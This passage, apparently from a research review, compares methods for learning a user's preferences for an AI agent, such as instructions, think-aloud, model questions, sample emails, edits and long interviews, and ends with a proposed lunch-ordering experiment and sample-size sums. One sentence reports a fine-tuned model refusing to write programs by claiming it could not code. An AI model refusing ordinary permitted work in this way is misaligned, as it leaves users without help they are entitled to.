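| The result is good | A comparison that doesn't rely on the user's opinion | The fare paid and the lowest fare that day for a flight meeting the same requirements |
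| The process saves time | Recorded time, with and without the agent | Minutes spent instructing, checking and correcting it, on trips assigned at random |
| The agent represents the person | Agreement on new cases | Flights the traveller chooses before seeing the agent's choice |
| Users in general are satisfied | Answers from a random sample | Paid follow-up questions, including to people who never leave ratings |

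For a specification, agreement on new cases matters most, and it should be compared with two baselines. The first is how often an agent that knows nothing about the person matches their choices. If the traveller's agent and a generic agent each match seven of the traveller's ten choices, the specification has added nothing so far, even if the traveller feels well represented. The second is how often the traveller gives the same answers a few weeks later. The new cases should include topics that never came up in the interview, because Fell's agents had the least information about those.

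The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is a reason to wait until after the trip to ask the traveller about satisfaction. The designer should then ask separately about the flight, the work of booking it, and whether the agent chose as the traveller would have. Asking which of two agents the traveller would rather keep may add little, given how people chose between agents in the lottery experiment.

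Satisfaction and the second measure will sometimes conflict. Suppose the traveller is delighted with a flight that cost $60 more than another that met every requirement in the specification. The designer can show them both flights and ask again. If they now wish they had taken the cheaper one, the high rating depended on not knowing about it, and the agent needs to search better. If they still prefer the flight they took, perhaps because they like the airline, the specification was missing a requirement.

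## Which methods predict choices and satisfaction best

Suppose the designer of a travel-booking agent has ten minutes with each new traveller. The traveller could write an instruction, talk through a flight search, criticise a few itineraries or answer a model's questions. The designer wants to know which method would lead the agent to book the trips travellers end up happiest with.

Researchers have compared several of these methods, but they have largely left out satisfaction with a finished task, the outcome that matters most to the designer. They have mostly measured outcomes that are easier to collect. Some studies test whether a method predicts what people choose next, and others ask people to judge a sample, such as a draft email.

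### Adding speech to a record of choices

Past choices did better than written instructions in the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predictions improve further when people also say what they are thinking. The study used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles.

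For each person, a language model (Llama-3.1-70B) wrote short programs that use the details of a choice to predict what the person will pick. The model worked from nine of the person's choices, with or without the person's speech. At each step, it received the best program so far and tried to write a better one.

Xie and colleagues scored the programs on the other ten choices, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A lower score is better:

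BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the program, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the program assigned to the choices the person made. The first term penalises complicated programs, because a program with enough parameters can fit almost anything. A program with no parameters that gives every option a 50% chance scores 13.9 on ten choices. One with two parameters that gives each choice the person made a 70% chance scores lower, at 11.7, because its better predictions outweigh the penalty.

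The programs written with the help of speech scored better for 59.7% of people (43 of 72). The average improvement was statistically significant (t(71) = −3.41, p = 0.001) and, by a rough calculation, equal to about 0.4 standard deviations of the differences between people's two scores. A split of 43 to 29 could easily arise by chance (sign test, p = 0.13), so the significant average depends on the gains being larger than the losses.

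All 72 people thought aloud, with no silent control group, so the experiment shows only that speech helps predict the choices people make while talking. If talking made them more careful, as it seems to have made the students in Russo and colleagues' study, the same programs might do worse at predicting choices people make in silence. An agent will mostly be acting for people who are not thinking aloud.

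The study also used the same ten test choices to pick the winning program and to score it. This raised the scores of both kinds of program, but not necessarily equally. If speech led the model to try a wider variety of programs, the best of them would tend to score higher on those ten choices by luck alone. Scoring the winners on a third set of choices, held back until the end, would remove this advantage.

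For 69.4% of people, adding speech also changed the kind of program that won. Many of the programs that won without speech compared the two gambles directly, while the search with speech more often settled on programs that first combine each gamble's prizes and probabilities into a single value. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that speech reveals how people decide. But the search is partly random, and they don't report how often two searches with the same information end in different kinds of program. They also don't report match rates, so a designer can't tell how many more choices an agent would get right with speech.

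### Letting a model ask the questions

A designer can have a language model interview people instead of leaving them to work out what an agent needs to know. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this with 388 people and GPT-4. The topics were which online articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

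People had up to five minutes to describe their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered yes-or-no questions, answered open-ended questions or judged invented examples, all supplied by GPT-4. Everyone then gave yes-or-no answers about new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of a "yes" from what the person had told it. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person answered "yes" and 0.2 if they answered "no".

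Questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted toward the score. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the difference on the stolen bread topic was not statistically significant. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often found it less demanding.

For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One person wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu. People were also too confident in what they had written. Their average rating of how well it covered their preferences about articles fell from 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the new cases to 3.9 afterwards. For stolen bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

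Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. People who had answered questions said "yes" to the new cases about as often as people who had written a paragraph. This is evidence against a large effect, but each group had only 19 to 31 people, and writing a paragraph might have changed people's answers too. The answers also had no consequences, because nobody had to read the articles they said "yes" to.

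Software engineers have since built agents to interview clients about what they want from a program before anyone writes it. The engineers usually score an interview by coverage, the share of requirements on a prepared list that the interview uncovers. In *LLMREI* (2025), a chatbot fully uncovered up to 60.94% of the requirements in its test scenarios and partly uncovered another 12.76%.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, had their agent work from a checklist instead of improvising. The agent builds the checklist from descriptions of other websites and arranges it as a tree, for example from interaction to search to sorting rules. After each answer, it picks the most relevant item it hasn't covered, and it drops branches that the client says they don't need.

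In 101 scenarios with simulated clients, the agent brought out 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first description, compared with 52% for the best of five rivals and 13% for GPT-5.1 with no special instructions. The gap was widest for visual style, where the agent brought out 55% and the best rival 17%, apparently because chatbots rarely ask about style without instructions to do so. A traveller's agent could similarly fail to ask about seats or meals.

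Jin and colleagues also tested the agent with six students, who played clients such as a salon owner or the manager of a ski resort. The students rated its effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the best alternative. However, these ratings cover only the interview. Nobody built the salon's booking system, and even if someone had, a student playing the salon owner would not have had to use it.

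High coverage also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on the answers. In the *Is That Clear?* (2026) experiment, one assistant asks about a preference and then recommends something that violates it. In each scenario, such as choosing a smart lock, the recommendation has three parts and the assistant asks about two of them, so the researchers can compare mistakes on those two with mistakes on the third. The same comparison would be useful for an AI travel agent, since a traveller may mind a middle seat more after being asked where they like to sit.

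### Learning from good examples

People can also show an agent what they want by doing a little of the work themselves. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 16 people, many of them PhD students used to writing prompts, each wrote four sample emails or edited GPT-4's drafts until they liked them. They also wrote and revised a prompt telling GPT-4 how to write for them. Later they compared pairs of new emails without knowing which method had produced each one.

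The main result strongly favours the samples. DITTO, a method that trains a model to prefer the person's own emails to anything it writes itself, won 68.8% of its comparisons, while the written prompts won 46.9%. But the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on the samples for DITTO and gave the prompts to GPT-4 without any training, so the two methods differed in model and training as well as in what people had provided.

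Giving GPT-4 either the sample emails or the written prompt compares the two kinds of information more fairly. GPT-4 won 51.6% of its comparisons with the samples (66 of 128) and 46.9% with the prompt (60 of 128). Most of DITTO's advantage therefore seems to come from how it uses the samples, not from samples being much more informative than a prompt. That advantage still helps a designer who can train a separate model for each user, but DITTO's training also made the model forget things. The model sometimes refused to write programs, saying that it had no idea how to write code.

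One of the researchers also made 500 choices between pairs of Mistral's emails, to see whether choices could replace samples. Training on all 500 worked less well than training on four sample emails. This seems to be the opposite of what Ellis and Huang found, since their agent learned as much from two lottery choices as from a whole instruction. The results probably differ because the lotteries varied in ways people cared about, whereas two generic emails may both be nothing like what the person would write. In that case, the agent learns little about the email they want from seeing which one they chose.

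### Learning from corrections

People's edits to a draft could serve the same purpose as sample emails. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a short description of the preference behind each edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new document, the agent looked up the descriptions from similar documents and followed them. This reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing.

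The user in those tests was also GPT-4, editing according to preferences the researchers had given it. In small checks with people, seven judged the quality of 15 pairs of texts, and three others edited summaries to fit a preference someone else had written, so no one was teaching the agent their own preferences.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried a simplified version with real users. People edited ten summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit either children or busy managers. For one group, the system did not learn from the edits. For another, it received the last five drafts with the person's corrections, and for a third, it kept a running list of the person's preferences. In a simulation with GPT-4o as the user, both ways of learning had produced better drafts after a single edit.

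With people, the drafts did not significantly improve for the group with no learning or the group whose corrections served as examples. In the group with the running list, the drafts came closer to the edited versions (p = 0.003). But that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to have cut sentences without rewording much. If people edit less because they are tired, the last draft looks better than it is. The list was also often unhelpful. One correct entry was that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but it didn't include the lengths of the two versions, and the next summaries were no shorter.

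Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people and analysed 30. They excluded 12 who didn't finish, 18 who finished in under five minutes, and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. The last exclusion is a problem for learning from edits, because people may leave a draft unchanged when they like it or when they can't be bothered to fix it. Looser exclusion rules didn't change the conclusions.

The study also tested the assumption that fewer edits mean a happier user. Before editing, people rated how well each summary suited its audience, from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated at only −0.32 with the amount of editing that followed, so editing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. An agent that learns to minimise edits may therefore not be learning to satisfy users.

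Edits can still contain information about a user's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own style, and the edited texts did become more like their own writing. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft than write alone or use the model's text unchanged. But Gröner and Chiou found it harder to extract information about style from edits than results from simulated users had suggested.

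### What long interviews predict

Park and colleagues ran the largest test of whether a model can use someone's account of their life to predict their answers. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, and participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves and filled in surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| What the model had | Share of survey answers predicted |
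|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's own short paragraph | 59.7% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The paragraph was almost no help in predicting people's answers. Predictions from the interview were halfway in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and people's consistency with their own answers. Ordinary survey questions did as well as the interview, though they had an advantage because one survey answer helps predict another. Still, the result suggests that a designer with a good questionnaire may not need an interview.

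The interview also doesn't have to last two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the model still predicted 67.1% of the answers. But the remaining fifth was scattered across every topic, whereas an interview that stopped after 24 minutes would have left most topics out.

The interview gave the model no advantage, however, when people's choices involved money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. With the interview, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice every time gave the same error, and using basic demographic facts gave 0.27. People's own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later, so more accurate predictions were possible.

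Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when something is at stake. The models also predicted that people would act more like calculating profit-seekers than they did, and adding biographical information did not correct this, however much was given. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which tested typed interviews on people's decisions in dilemmas, states a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies".

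This is a reason for caution about agents that spend money, though sharing with a stranger is not much like buying a flight. Ellis and Huang's written instructions did help predict choices with real payoffs, perhaps because they were about the same kind of choice the agent would face. An AI travel agent may therefore learn more from a traveller's account of their last three bookings than from their life story.

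### The methods side by side

Each percentage in the table below can be compared only with the alternative in its own row, because people are more predictable in some tasks than in others.

| Method | Outcome predicted | Result against the alternative | Study and sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | New lottery choices | 71%, against 65% with no information | Ellis and Huang, 267 people | People could see their past choices as they wrote |
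| Past choices | New lottery choices | 74%, against 71% for the instruction | Ellis and Huang, 267 people | Only lotteries |
| Concurrent think-aloud | New choices between gambles | Better than choices alone for 59.7% of people | Xie and colleagues, 72 people | No silent group |
| Retrospective think-aloud | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Critique of examples | Favourite flat in the full catalogue | 72% found it with suggested examples, 45% without | Viappiani and colleagues, 40 students | Both versions used critique |
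| Questions from a model | Yes-or-no answers about new cases | Better than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons | Li and colleagues, 388 people | Small groups, and answers had no consequences |
| Long interview | Survey answers | 69.4%, against 59.7% for a short paragraph | Park and colleagues, 1,052 people | No gain for choices with money at stake |
| Sample emails | Preferred email | 51.6% of comparisons won, against 46.9% for a written prompt, both with GPT-4 | Shaikh and colleagues, 16 people | A difference of six comparisons |
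| Edits | Closeness of later drafts to the edited versions | No significant gain from past edits used as examples | Gröner and Chiou, 30 people | The amount of editing barely tracks people's ratings |

Written instructions did worse in most of the rows that compare another method with them, but usually by only a few points, and the people who wrote them had no help. The table has no column for satisfaction with a finished task because there is no evidence on it for any row. Project Deal and Fell's energy study measured satisfaction, but neither compared ways of eliciting preferences.

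### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to elicitation methods, give the resulting specifications to the same agent, and ask people how satisfied they are before and after they experience the result. Ordering lunch would be a better task for this than booking flights, because flights are expensive and people wait weeks to experience the result. The agent could order for everyone from the same 50 restaurants with the same budget, and people would know within the hour whether they liked the food.

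Five groups would cover the main methods. One would write an instruction, one would choose between meals in silence, one would make the same choices while thinking aloud, one would criticise suggested meals, and one would answer a model's questions. Everyone should get ten minutes, since a long interview might otherwise beat a short instruction only because it took longer. The agent should receive the raw record of each session, so that an analyst's interpretation doesn't affect what it orders. The researchers should wait a week before the first lunch so that any temporary effect of the session can fade.

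People know whether someone has interviewed them, but they can be blinded to whose specification the agent used. Each person could get one lunch based on their own specification and another based on a stranger's from the same group, in random order. If people like the stranger's lunch just as much, the method has captured nothing specific to them. This design would also control for the trust that Fell's participants seemed to develop simply from helping to design their agents.

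The think-aloud group should get a third lunch, which the agent orders using only their choices. Comparing it with the lunch based on both choices and speech would show what the speech adds, as Xie and colleagues tried to do. Comparing it with the silent group's lunches would show whether talking changed the choices themselves, which those researchers couldn't determine from their data.

People would rate each lunch when they see the order and again after eating, and a different method could score best each time. For example, a traveller who tells an interviewer they want to eat more salad may be pleased to see one on the order but less pleased after eating it. Late deliveries and cold soup would lower some of the second ratings, but random assignment should spread these problems evenly across the groups.

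The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For two groups of equal size, it is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here d is the difference between the groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. For a d of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or 392 people per group.

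A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in satisfaction is small. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, it is about a quarter of a point. A random person from the better group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. There is reason to expect differences about this small between elicitation methods. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that knew how a simulated user liked to interact with agents that didn't. Language models acting as judges rated the experience only 7.6% higher on average when the agent knew the user's preferences, or about a quarter of a point out of five. That is the gap between full knowledge and none, so two elicitation methods that each capture part of what a person wants should usually differ by less.

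By the same formula, a study with 30 people per group, like most of those run by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.72 standard deviations or more. With ten per group, roughly the size of Gröner and Chiou's, the minimum rises to 1.25. When studies this small find no difference between two methods, that is weak evidence that none exists.

Five groups of 392 make 1,960 people. If the researchers want to compare each of the other four methods with the written instruction, they should also use a stricter significance level, because running four tests makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by four raises the requirement to about 557 people per group.

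Adjusting for how people rate the stranger's lunch can reduce the sample needed, because some people give high ratings to everything and this rating helps to measure that tendency. If people's ratings of the two lunches correlate at 0.5, the adjustment cuts the sample by a quarter, from 392 to 294 per group, or from 557 to about 418.

A single rating is also a noisy measure of satisfaction. If its reliability is 0.5, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.14 in the ratings, and the basic sample size needed doubles from 392 to 784 people per group. Averaging each person's ratings over three lunches of the same kind would raise the reliability to 0.75 and reduce the sample size needed to about 523 per group.

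Even so, the experiment is affordable. With 392 people in each group, two lunches for everyone and a third for the think-aloud group come to 4,312 lunches. At $15 each, they would cost about $65,000, compared with about $1.7 million for the same number of $400 flights. The result would apply most directly to agents that order food. A method that works for lunch might fail to reveal a traveller's dislike of long layovers.
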